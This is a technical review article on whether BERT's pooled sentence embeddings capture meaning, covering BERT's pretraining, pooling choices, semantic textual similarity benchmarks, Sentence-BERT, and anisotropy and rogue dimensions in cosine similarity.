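# Do BERT's sentence embeddings capture meaning? What similarity tests, probes and reconstruction show

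## What a BERT sentence embedding is, and what capturing meaning would require

A sentence embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole sentence. Search engines and similar programs use these vectors because comparing two lists of numbers takes far less computation than comparing two texts. BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018, and it soon became a common source of sentence embeddings. BERT outputs one vector for every word or piece of a word, and users combine these into a single vector for the sentence. In a tutorial on the procedure, McCormick (2019) gave search as the first use for the result. People disagree about whether the combined vector captures the sentence's meaning, partly because they mean different things by "captures".

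### How BERT processes a sentence

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and represents each token by 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

A tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". The tokenizer also puts a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), before the first word and a separator after the last. For each token, BERT looks up three vectors of 768 numbers, all learned in pretraining, and adds them: one for the word piece, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts.

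The sums then pass through the 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sequence, including later ones, and a small network transforms the mixture. The top layer outputs a vector for each token that depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

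Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks, using about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. One task is masked-word prediction, in which BERT has to predict a random 15% of the tokens, each from the final vector at its position. The researchers replace 80% of these tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leave 10% unchanged. If "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", the input usually becomes "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes becomes "my dog is apple", and sometimes stays the same. They argue that this mixture forces the model to keep a context-dependent vector for every token, because the input doesn't show which of the visible words it will have to predict.

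In next-sentence prediction, BERT receives two texts and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the pairs it did, as "he bought a gallon of milk" might follow "the man went to the store". In the other half, the second text, such as "penguins are flightless birds", comes from a random place in the corpus. BERT makes the prediction from the final vector at the [CLS] position, and the trained model is right 97 to 98% of the time.

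Neither of BERT's pretraining tasks requires a vector that sums up one sentence. Masked-word prediction adds up the errors at separate positions, and the vector at each position is used to predict only the word there. Each position can draw on the others for context in every layer, so no single vector has to represent the whole sentence. Next-sentence prediction does train a single vector, [CLS], but only to answer whether the second of two "sentences" follows the first. These "sentences" are arbitrary stretches of text, typically much longer than a sentence. When the second does not follow the first, it is random text, so a shared topic will often be enough to decide. Devlin and colleagues say in a footnote that the [CLS] vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning" because it was trained with next-sentence prediction.

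A model built to produce sentence vectors has a different kind of training objective from BERT's. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) jointly trained an encoder that turned a sentence from a book into a vector and a decoder that reconstructed the neighbouring sentences from that vector. The decoder's only information about the encoded sentence is its vector, so a poor summary makes the reconstruction less accurate. BERT's pretraining doesn't require it to reconstruct sentences from a single vector.

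### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the encoder's own weights. Devlin and colleagues add a small output layer to BERT and then train the whole model on labelled examples of the task. The alternative is to freeze the encoder, which keeps BERT's pretrained weights fixed, and train only a separate model that takes BERT's outputs as input.

Devlin and colleagues compared fine-tuning BERT with feeding its frozen vectors to a separate model on named-entity recognition, which means tagging the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A recurrent network given frozen token vectors from the top four layers, joined end to end, scored 96.1. So the frozen vectors hold nearly everything this task needs. But the network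 received every token's vector and labelled individual words, so the result doesn't show what information survives when the whole sequence is collapsed into one vector.

The fine-tuned results can mislead in the other direction. On the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for closeness of meaning, fine-tuned BERT-base reaches a Spearman rank correlation of 0.858 with the human ratings. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two sets of scores put the same items. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, 0 when they have nothing to do with each other and −1 when one reverses the other. For N items without ties,

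ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks. A score of 0.858 is high, but BERT received both sentences of each pair as one sequence, and self-attention ran between the words of one and the words of the other. No embedding of a single sentence figures in it.

Some encoders, of which Sentence-BERT is the best known, start from BERT's weights and are then trained to produce good sentence vectors. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) lists three approaches that have given tangible results: averaging all the token vectors, writing a prompt that condenses the sentence into a single token, and using a model fine-tuned for the purpose. It calls the last "definitely the most efficient option". A good result for Sentence-BERT shows what BERT can do after the right further training, but is weak evidence about what its weights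 captured before that training.

### From many vectors to one

Write h₀ for BERT's final vector at the [CLS] position and h₁, …, hₙ for the vectors of the sentence's n tokens. The two usual sentence embeddings are

[CLS] vector: c = h₀

mean pooling: m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Both have 768 numbers, whether the sentence has three words or forty. The bert-as-service package averages the second-to-last layer by default, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, while other people average the last layer. Results for "mean-pooled BERT" in two papers may therefore come from different vectors. The choice of layer can matter. In the named-entity experiment, the second-to-last layer alone scored 95.6 and the last layer 94.9.

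To compare two embeddings u and v, the usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so adding up the token vectors gives the same cosines as averaging them.

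Averaging is a crude way to represent a sentence with older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods from before BERT that give each word one vector regardless of context. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same five words, so their averages are identical. Their cosine is exactly 1, and no later processing can recover who was bitten. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested this limitation in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* by training classifiers on averages of context-free vectors. Accuracy stayed at chance when the task was to detect two swapped neighbouring words, or two clauses in the wrong order. The same averages did well on other properties, such as the tense of the main verb.

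The argument does not apply to BERT's token vectors, because "dog" gets a different vector in "the dog bit the man" than in "the man bit the dog". This difference comes from the position vectors. Without them, self-attention would treat the sentence as an unordered collection, each word would get the same vector in both sentences, and the two averages would again be identical. With them, the averages generally differ, but the architecture guarantees no more than that. Only experiments can show how large the difference is and whether it encodes the roles of biter and bitten consistently across sentences.

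### Thought vectors and Mooney's objection

The idea that one vector could hold a sentence's meaning is older than BERT, and so is the best-known objection to it. Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave an invited talk at an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop on 26 June 2014 (ACL, *Workshop Program*, 2014). He said on one slide, with two masked expletives, that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector.

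People usually quote the line without the rest of the slide. Mooney, in *Semantic Parsing*, was discussing ways to build a vector for a phrase from the vectors of its words, and complained that none of them had the full representational or inferential power of first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "not" and relations between things. The talk was about semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into such a formal language. Its first example turns "What is the smallest state by area?" into a query that a geography database can execute to return Rhode Island. By that standard, a representation of meaning is something a machine can draw conclusions from. Mooney also criticized logic in the same slides for ignoring that meaning comes in degrees, and proposed a hybrid in which logical formulas represent the structure of a sentence and word vectors supply weighted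 rules, such as that slicing is probably cutting.

Three months later, the single vector had its first big success, in machine translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes a system in which one recurrent network turns an English sentence into a vector of fixed dimension and a second network generates the French translation from it. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences (usually of one to four words) a system's output shares with a reference text and penalizes output that is too short. BLEU scores are reported on a scale from 0 to 1 or, as here, from 0 to 100.

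*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that the quality of single-vector translation fell sharply as sentences got longer, and suggests that the network preserves some of a long sentence's topics at the expense of others. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, called the fixed-length vector a bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector per word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation, a technique now called attention. Their system scored 26.8 BLEU, against 17.8 for a single-vector system trained on the same data. In one example, a doctor admits a patient "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector system translated the first half of the sentence correctly but then made the admission depend on somebody's state of health.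 The sequence-to-sequence system did better than either of these on the same language pair, so the comparison does not prove single vectors hopeless, but it explains why the field moved on. BERT builds on attention, and pooling its output into a single vector brings the bottleneck back.

Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, popularized the term "thought vector". Android Authority (2015) reported from an interview that Google was working to encode thoughts as sequences of numbers, and that Hinton thought this could give machines something like common sense within a decade. In a Royal Society talk that year, quoted in BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019), Hinton spoke of converting a sentence into a vector "that captures the meaning of the sentence".

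Cheng and Callison-Burch (2019), in *Bilingual is At Least Monolingual (BALM)*, formally defined the idea and applied it to BERT. For a language L and a fixed whole number k, a thought-space S(L, k) is an embedding of the sentences of L as points in ℝᵏ. For mean-pooled BERT-base, k is 768. Each language has its own space, and the definition does not require an English sentence to be near its German translation. Cheng and Callison-Burch trained a separate network to map the German space to the English one.

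This definition of thought is very permissive. Assigning each English sentence its own random point would satisfy it. The definition requires only a fixed length, so experiments must establish anything interesting about a particular thought-space.

### Four claims inside "captures meaning"

In the weakest sense, an embedding captures meaning if *the information is present*, so that some procedure, however complicated, could recover what the sentence says from the vector. If Mooney's remark were about storage, it would be wrong. At the usual 32 bits per number, 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits, while any sequence of 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 fits into 300. Reconstruction tests whether the information is present by training a decoder to write out the original sentence from the embedding alone. Success on unfamiliar sentences shows that the words and their order survived pooling,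 although a decoder that has learned which sentences are likely can guess some of the rest. Failure is weaker evidence, because the decoder may be at fault. Word overlap can also be a misleading score. If a decoder turns "the dog bit the man" into "the man bit the dog", all five words and three of the four adjacent word pairs match the original. BLEU penalises the longer sequences that no longer match, but it would penalise a harmless rewording in the same way.

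A compressed text file also contains all the information in its sentence, but nobody would call it a representation of meaning. A stronger claim is that *a simple reader can extract the information*. The evidence for this claim comes from probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of a sentence from its embedding while the encoder stays frozen. If a probe can tell past from present tense in sentences it was not trained on, then the encoder stores what Conneau and colleagues call "readable tense information". Researchers disagree about how small the classifier must be for its success to count as evidence about the encoder, since a powerful enough one could work out the property even from an embedding that doesn't make it easy to extract.

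Embedding search also requires *distances to follow meaning*, so that sentences close in meaning have a high cosine and sentences far apart in meaning have a low one. Direct tests of this include rank correlation with human similarity ratings, controlled pairs in which a small change of wording reverses the meaning or a large one preserves it, and checks of whether a multilingual model places translations near each other. A probe can sometimes read information from embeddings even when their distances don't follow meaning. Suppose two sentence vectors share a part of length 1 and differ in one further coordinate, which is 0.1 when the dog bites the man and −0.1 when the man bites the dog. A probe can identify the biter every time, but the cosine between the vectors is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, so a search engine would treat the sentences as near-duplicates. Real embeddings show a similar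 gap. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) reports that frozen BERT did well on text classification and on probes for syntax but fell far behind other models on semantic similarity.

The last claim is that *a model uses the information*. BERT itself never uses the mean-pooled vector, because users compute the average after BERT has finished. The claim must therefore concern either the token vectors as they pass from layer to layer or a later model that takes the pooled vector as input. Evidence for it comes from intervention, in which researchers change or erase one property in the vector, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model's output changes to match. A high score on a practical task is weak evidence. Conneau and colleagues cite a finding that checking only for negation words gives good accuracy on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, so a model can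 do well on that test with very little of either sentence's meaning.

Cheng and Callison-Burch write that their work "definitely contradicts" Mooney, because a decoder could rebuild image captions from mean-pooled BERT vectors. Their experiment also fine-tuned BERT's own weights, so at face value the result supports the claim that vectors from a fine-tuned encoder contain the information in captions. Mooney was asking for a representation that supports inference as logic does, and a vector could allow perfect reconstruction without coming any closer to that.

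## Agreement with human judgments of sentence similarity

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the standard test of whether distances between embeddings follow meaning. People rate thousands of sentence pairs for similarity in meaning, and researchers check whether the embeddings' cosine similarities rank the pairs in the same order. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, found that frozen BERT did worse on this test than averages of GloVe vectors, which ignore context and word order. This result is a good reason to be cautious about comparing BERT's vectors by cosine, but it is much weaker evidence that the vectors lack the sentence's meaning.

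### How people rate the pairs

A yearly competition produced most of the STS datasets between 2012 and 2017. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the last round and the rating scale, which runs from 0 for no overlap in meaning to 5 for the same meaning. For example, "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score 2 because they share some details but aren't equivalent. A sentence about a dog running through snow and one about a racing driver in the mud score 0.

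Five crowd workers rated each English pair from 2017, and the organisers averaged their scores. The workers needed no training in linguistics. Cer and colleagues also selected 8,628 English pairs from all six years to form the STS Benchmark, with 1,379 reserved for testing. The sentences come from news, image captions and internet forums.

To test an encoder, researchers embed each sentence separately, compute the cosine for each pair, and correlate the cosines with the ratings. The competition used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych consider Pearson badly suited to STS and use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs, so an encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can still get a perfect score. By convention, papers report either correlation multiplied by 100.

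### Frozen BERT against averaged word vectors

Reimers and Gurevych used seven datasets: the yearly STS tasks from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark, and SICK-R, a set of sentence pairs rated for relatedness. None of the encoders in this comparison had been trained on STS ratings.

| Embedding | Average of seven datasets | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 61.32 | 58.02 |
| Mean-pooled BERT | 54.81 | 46.35 |
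| BERT's [CLS] vector | 29.19 | 16.50 |
| Sentence-BERT (base size) | 74.89 | 77.03 |

Mean-pooled BERT scored lower than GloVe on six of the seven datasets and higher only on SICK-R. The [CLS] vector scored lowest on all seven, which fits Devlin and colleagues' own warning about using it without fine-tuning.

*Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) supports the [CLS] result, reporting a Pearson correlation of 17.18 on the STS Benchmark's test pairs. The gap between BERT and GloVe is less certain. The same paper reports 54.22 for mean-pooled BERT, while Cer and colleagues had measured only 40.6 for averaged GloVe vectors and 56.5 for word2vec on those pairs, also by Pearson. Differences in preprocessing, the version of the word vectors and the type of correlation could all contribute to the disagreement.

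*ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that two widely used STS pipelines differ in implementation details and give inconsistent results. Mean-pooled BERT has no clear advantage over averaged word vectors on STS, and whether it is worse than GloVe depends on the set-up.

### Sentence-BERT's remedy

BERT could already predict similarity well if it was fine-tuned and processed both sentences together, but this was slow. Reimers and Gurevych calculate that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs of the model, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With one vector per sentence, it takes 10,000 runs and about five seconds. They therefore aimed to train BERT to produce vectors that could be compared directly.

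They start with two copies of BERT that share the same weights. Each copy reads one sentence of a pair and never sees the other's words. Mean pooling turns the outputs into two vectors, u and v, of n numbers each. The system then joins u, v and the absolute differences between their entries into one list of 3n numbers, and a single trainable matrix W turns the list into probabilities for three labels:

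o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

The softmax function makes the three outputs positive and add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts both W and BERT's weights to reduce the error, keeping the two copies of BERT identical.

The labels come from two collections totaling about a million sentence pairs, in which people marked whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "The man is asleep". One training pass over the data took less than 20 minutes. After training, the matrix W is no longer needed, and users compare the pooled vectors by cosine.

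The average on the seven datasets rose from 54.81 to 74.89, and to 76.55 for the larger BERT, although the model was not trained on similarity ratings. A likely reason is the classifier's use of the term |u − v|. The classifier is so simple that the encoder has to produce embeddings that are easy to classify, and one simple way to do that is to make the difference small for sentences that agree.

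Sentence-BERT is fine-tuned, so its score doesn't measure frozen BERT, but it hints at what pretraining supplied. InferSent, an older recurrent network that started from GloVe vectors and random weights, trained on the same kind of entailment data and averaged 65.01. BERT's architecture may explain some of the ten-point difference, but Sentence-BERT's fine-tuning took only 20 minutes, which is very little time to learn English. Much of what it needed was probably already in the pretrained weights, in a form that cosine similarity did not pick up.

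### Layers, pooling and prompts

Frozen BERT's score on semantic textual similarity (STS) tests depends on how the sentence vector is extracted. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* compares many ways of doing this with BERT-base, without changing its weights, on the seven datasets used by Reimers and Gurevych plus one more. The mean of the last layer scored 53.2, and averaging the first and last layers together raised the score to 61.3.

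Weighting the tokens raised the score of the first-and-last-layer average further, to 69.2. The study weights each token by log(N/d), where N is the number of documents in a reference collection and d is the number that contain the token, so a word like "the" counts for almost nothing and a rare noun counts for a lot. Standardising the resulting embeddings, by shifting and scaling each of the 768 coordinates to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the sentences, added another 0.6.

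Another approach uses BERT's pretraining task, predicting masked words, to summarise the sentence. The sentence goes into a template such as "This sentence means", followed by a masked word, and the vector at the mask serves as the embedding. The simplest template scored 63.4, and a version with three masks scored 70.4. The best result for frozen BERT, 71.6, came from a longer template combined with token weighting and a rescaling of the coordinates. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers searched for templates by hand, compared them on these same tasks, and took the word frequencies from the test sentences.

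So the same weights can score 53 or nearly 72, but none of the adjustments reached the 81.5 that SimCSE, a fine-tuned encoder, scored on these datasets.

The early layers did best on STS, which is odd if STS tests deep understanding, because their vectors have had the least chance to incorporate context. Classifiers trained on the embeddings, by contrast, generally did best with the tenth layer. One explanation is that STS scores depend heavily on which words a sentence contains.

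### How far word overlap goes

Cer and colleagues included a baseline that represents a sentence only by which words occur in it, with no information about their meaning. If two sentences have n and m distinct words and share k of them, their cosine is k/√(nm). "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" each have seven distinct words and share six, so their cosine is 6/7, or 0.86. For the bird in the sink and the birdie in the basin, it is 3/√48, or 0.43. Human raters instead judged the bird pair more similar, giving it 5 and the canoe pair 1.8.

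Even so, the baseline reached an average Pearson correlation of 53.7 across that year's main tracks, which would have placed it 23rd among the 44 submissions that entered every track. When a pair's sentences were in different languages, a translation program first translated the non-English one into English. Sentences with similar meanings usually share words, and examples like the canoe are too rare to lower the correlation much.

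*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* uses an even better control, which gives every token in BERT's vocabulary a random vector of 768 numbers and represents a sentence by the average of its tokens' vectors. Two random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so "sofa" is no closer to "couch" than to "parliament", and only shared tokens can make two sentences similar.

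| Treatment | BERT, first and last layers | Random token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Rare tokens weighted up | 69.2 | 66.4 |
| Weighted and standardised | 69.8 | 66.4 |

BERT's last layer alone scored 53.2, only 2.9 points above the random vectors. With the best treatment for each, BERT led by 3.4 points, though the random vectors were slightly ahead on the 2014 dataset. A rise in frozen BERT's STS score after some adjustment is therefore poor evidence that the adjustment has uncovered meaning, since most of the rise may come from counting shared words better.

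### One notion of similarity

Raters can also judge two sentences similar when they contradict each other. In another pair from 2017, one sentence describes a girl in the water with goggles and a swimming cap, and the other describes a girl in the water with neither. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same girl, but the raters gave the pair 3.0, which means roughly equivalent with some important information different. An embedding built for logical inference, which is what Mooney wanted, might reasonably put contradictory sentences far apart, and it would lose points here for doing so.

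High correlations can also hide serious mistakes. Cer and colleagues list the scores for the canoe pair from five leading systems, whose teams had all reached Pearson correlations of at least 0.82 on the English track. Four of the systems rated the pair 4.6 or higher out of 5, though few people would say that a man carrying a dog and a dog carrying a man are nearly the same event.

The ranking of methods can change on a dataset that defines similarity differently. Reimers and Gurevych also used 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. InferSent, which had beaten averaged GloVe vectors on ordinary STS, scored 26.63 on this dataset, below GloVe's 34.00. Weighted word counts beat both with 42.95. Sentence-BERT scored 74.13 after training on arguments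 from all three topics, but only 50.65 when tested on a topic left out of training.

### Cosine as the reader

A low STS score can mean that the vectors lack the relevant information or that cosine similarity fails to capture it. Standardisation helps to separate these possibilities because it adds no information about the individual sentence and can be reversed using the means and standard deviations. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* reports that standardising the plain average of BERT's first and last layers, with no token weighting, raised the STS score from 61.3 to 65.1. At least 3.8 points of the original shortfall therefore came from applying cosine similarity to unstandardised vectors rather than from missing information.

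In the same study, the adjustments brought almost no benefit when classifiers were trained on the embeddings for tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. Mean accuracy was 79.9 with plain averaging and at most 80.1 with the adjustments. The researchers' explanation is that a trained classifier can learn to pick out the useful part of a vector, whereas cosine similarity is influenced most by the coordinates that vary most. Replacing cosine with Euclidean or Manhattan distance doesn't solve this; Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results with all three. Part of the problem is anisotropy, the crowding of the vectors into a narrow range of directions.

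### Search, and the encoders of 2025 and 2026

None of this is much help to someone building a search engine that embeds the query and returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity to it, with no trained classifier in between. If cosine similarity doesn't reflect meaning, the person searching gets no benefit from whatever else the vectors contain.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (*MTEB*; Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) tests the same embeddings on many kinds of task, partly because STS scores correlate poorly with performance in other uses. Reimers also worked on this project. The table compares mean-pooled BERT with GloVe and with Contriever, an encoder that started from BERT and was trained further for search.

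| Task | How the embeddings are compared | GloVe | Frozen BERT | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | trained classifier | 57.29 | 61.66 | 66.68 |
| Clustering | grouping by distance | 27.73 | 30.12 | 41.10 |
| Detecting paraphrases and duplicates | cosine | 70.92 | 56.33 | 82.53 |
| STS | cosine | 61.85 | 54.36 | 76.51 |
| Retrieval | cosine | 21.62 | 10.59 | 41.88 |
| Average of all 56 English datasets | | 41.97 | 38.33 | 56.00 |

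The retrieval score depends on how many relevant documents appear in the top ten and how near the top they are. Frozen BERT got half of GloVe's score and a quarter of Contriever's. It did better than GloVe on tasks where a classifier was trained on the vectors, which we would expect if the information was present but badly arranged. But BERT was also slightly ahead in clustering, which uses no classifier, so this explanation doesn't quite fit. Only one of the 31 models in the English comparison did worse overall than frozen BERT.

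Encoders have improved much since then. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which has 677 million parameters, averages 71.7 on the second version of the English benchmark. BERT's 38.33 comes from the first version, which had a different selection of tasks, so the gap of more than 30 points is only a rough guide. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports that the same Jina model scores 94.83 on the STS Benchmark but only 83.59 on a harder version of the test. The drop suggests that matching the original ratings is easier than judging similarity robustly.

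The English-only BERT of 2018 could not compete on the multilingual benchmark that grew out of *MMTEB* (2025), a collaboration that collected more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages. In spring 2026, Microsoft's Harrier-OSS-v1-27B took first place on the benchmark's second version, averaging 74.3 over 131 tasks, against 72.3 for the previous best. Harrier has 27 billion parameters and represents a text by 5,376 numbers, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*.

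*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer relative of BERT, Google's small encoder of October 2026. It uses 271 million parameters for text and averages 68.46 on the second English benchmark. Like the usual BERT recipe, it takes the mean of the token vectors, and after one more linear layer it outputs 768 numbers, as many as BERT-base. Its training is very different, based partly on imitating a larger embedding model and partly on an objective that raises the cosine between texts that belong together relative to texts that don't. It also started from a much newer language model and saw about 2.9 trillion tokens in embedding training, so the objective alone can't explain its score. Still, averaging token vectors into 768 numbers clearly doesn't prevent a good similarity score.

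## Why unrelated sentences look alike to cosine similarity

BERT's vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine similarity. Many researchers blame this crowding, or anisotropy, for frozen BERT's poor scores on semantic textual similarity (STS). Corrections that spread the vectors out raise the scores, but they also change other things, so the higher scores only partly confirm this explanation.

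### How crowded the vectors are

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. The average is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions, and it approaches 1 as they crowd together. Ethayarajh ran BERT-base on sentences from the STS datasets and found crowding in every layer. Crowding generally increased in the higher layers, although the second-to-last layer was much more crowded than the last. Nearly all the layers that mix in context were more crowded than the input layer, so Ethayarajh suggested that crowding may be a by-product of adding context to the vectors.

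Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made the same measurement on 500,000 pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. The average cosine was 0.07 in BERT's input layer, 0.51 in the 11th layer and 0.37 in the 12th and last. It was 0.13 for word2vec, 0.10 for GloVe and 0.89 for the last layer of GPT-2, another language model. Vectors from BERT's last layer are therefore more alike than those from word2vec or GloVe, but much less alike than GPT-2's. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, credit Ethayarajh with showing that any two contextual word vectors have an average cosine of 0.99. But in Ethayarajh's paper that number comes from a hypothetical example, and the model with near-perfect similarity is GPT-2.

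These figures are for single tokens, and averaging can make the crowding worse. Suppose that all token vectors have the same length and that any two of them have cosine a. The averages of two different n-token sentences then have a cosine of

na / (1 + (n − 1)a)

With a = 0.37 and n = 20, this comes to 0.92. Averaging partly cancels the differences between words but keeps what they all share. The value should be lower for real sentences, because words from the same sentence are more alike than random words, so less of their content cancels. Still, averaging can turn moderate similarity between tokens into very high similarity between sentences.

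### What a shared component does to cosine

Suppose every sentence vector in a corpus has three coordinates. The first is always 10, and the other two vary around 0. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and a length of √101 each, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. This similarity comes entirely from the first coordinate, which is the same for every sentence. Subtracting the corpus average, (10, 0, 0), sets that coordinate to 0 and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles and have a cosine of 0.

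A constant like this does little harm to an STS score, which depends only on how the pairs are ranked by similarity. If the varying parts of the vectors are about equally long, adding the same large first coordinate to every vector moves the cosines closer to 1 but keeps them in order.

The ranking of pairs can change when the large coordinate varies. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) differ only in the first coordinate, but their cosine is 0.93, lower than the 0.99 between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). If the meaning is in the second and third coordinates, cosine ranks the wrong pair as more similar.

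### One coordinate out of 768

A single coordinate can supply most of the average cosine similarity between BERT's token vectors. The cosine of u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over their token pairs. In BERT's 11th layer, one coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine, and the next largest supplied 0.3%. In the last layer, one coordinate supplied 69%. They call such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and conclude that anisotropy isn't a property of the space as a whole. When they removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models they tested.

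They also checked whether the dominating coordinate affects how the pairs rank by similarity or only adds a constant to their cosines. They removed it and compared the new cosines with the originals. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones in the 11th layer, and 21% in the last layer. One coordinate out of 768 therefore largely determines which tokens count as similar in BERT's upper layers.

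That number seems to have little to do with meaning. In the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the values of the rogue dimensions depend heavily on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the input. To see how much the models rely on each dimension, they set it to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity influenced the predictions less than they influenced cosine. This mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in GPT-2's, where removing those dimensions changed the predictions very little.

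To correct this, they standardised the coordinates. They tested the change on pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, using one vector per word averaged over a few hundred sentences. Agreement with the ratings improved in all but BERT's early layers. The upper layers, which had scored worse than the middle ones, now did about as well or better. The upper layers therefore still held at least the information needed to match these ratings, although earlier researchers had taken their poor results as a sign that general word meaning gives way there to something specific to the training task.

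### The case that the meaning is present

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, asked the same question about sentences: do BERT's vectors contain too little meaning, or does cosine similarity fail to capture it? They argue that cosine similarity fails to capture it, and their argument starts from how BERT predicts masked words.

BERT scores each candidate word x for a context c by the dot product of two vectors, h_c for the context and w_x for the word. In a well-trained model, this product is approximately

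h_c · w_x ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ_c

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the word occurs in that context than it would by chance. The second term is the log of the word's overall frequency, and the third depends only on the context. For example, "She took her ___ for a walk" and "The ___ barked at the postman" both make "dog" likely, so training pulls both context vectors towards the vector for "dog", and hence towards each other. Contexts with similar meanings should therefore end up with similar vectors, even though BERT's training never compares two contexts directly.

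The dot product also has to reflect how common a word is, so word frequency affects where the vectors lie. Li and colleagues measured the vectors that BERT looks up for words before adding any context. The average length was 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for words ranked below 5,000. The average distance to a word's three nearest neighbours was also greater for the rarer group, at 1.30 compared with 0.77, which means that rare words are more thinly spread. Li and colleagues think that the average of a sentence's token vectors can land in one of the gaps between them, where closeness has no clear meaning.

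I̶t̶ is a plausible story with two weak links.

They draw conclusions about sentence vectors from word vectors that contain no context. The formula also describes the vector at a masked position, but sentences are embedded without masking. It is also unclear how word frequency fits with Timkey and van Schijndel's findings about full stops and first positions, although the full stop is one of the most frequent tokens.

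### Corrections that leave BERT's weights alone

The experiment in the same paper is better evidence than the theory. Li and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that converts each sentence vector u into a new vector g(u) of the same size. The aim is for the new vectors to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud centred on the origin with no preferred direction. Training maximises the average, over many sentences, of

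log p(g(u)) + log |det ∂g(u)/∂u|

where p is the density of the Gaussian. The first term is largest when g(u) lies at the origin, so on its own it would favour sending every sentence there. The second term measures how much g stretches or shrinks the space around u, and it penalises that kind of collapse.

The network is invertible because each of its layers can be reversed. A layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with x₂ + t(x₁), where t can be any neural network. Subtracting t(x₁) recovers x₂ exactly. The network therefore can't map two different vectors to the same one, and it adds no information about an individual sentence that BERT's vector lacked. BERT's weights stay fixed, and the training uses no similarity ratings.

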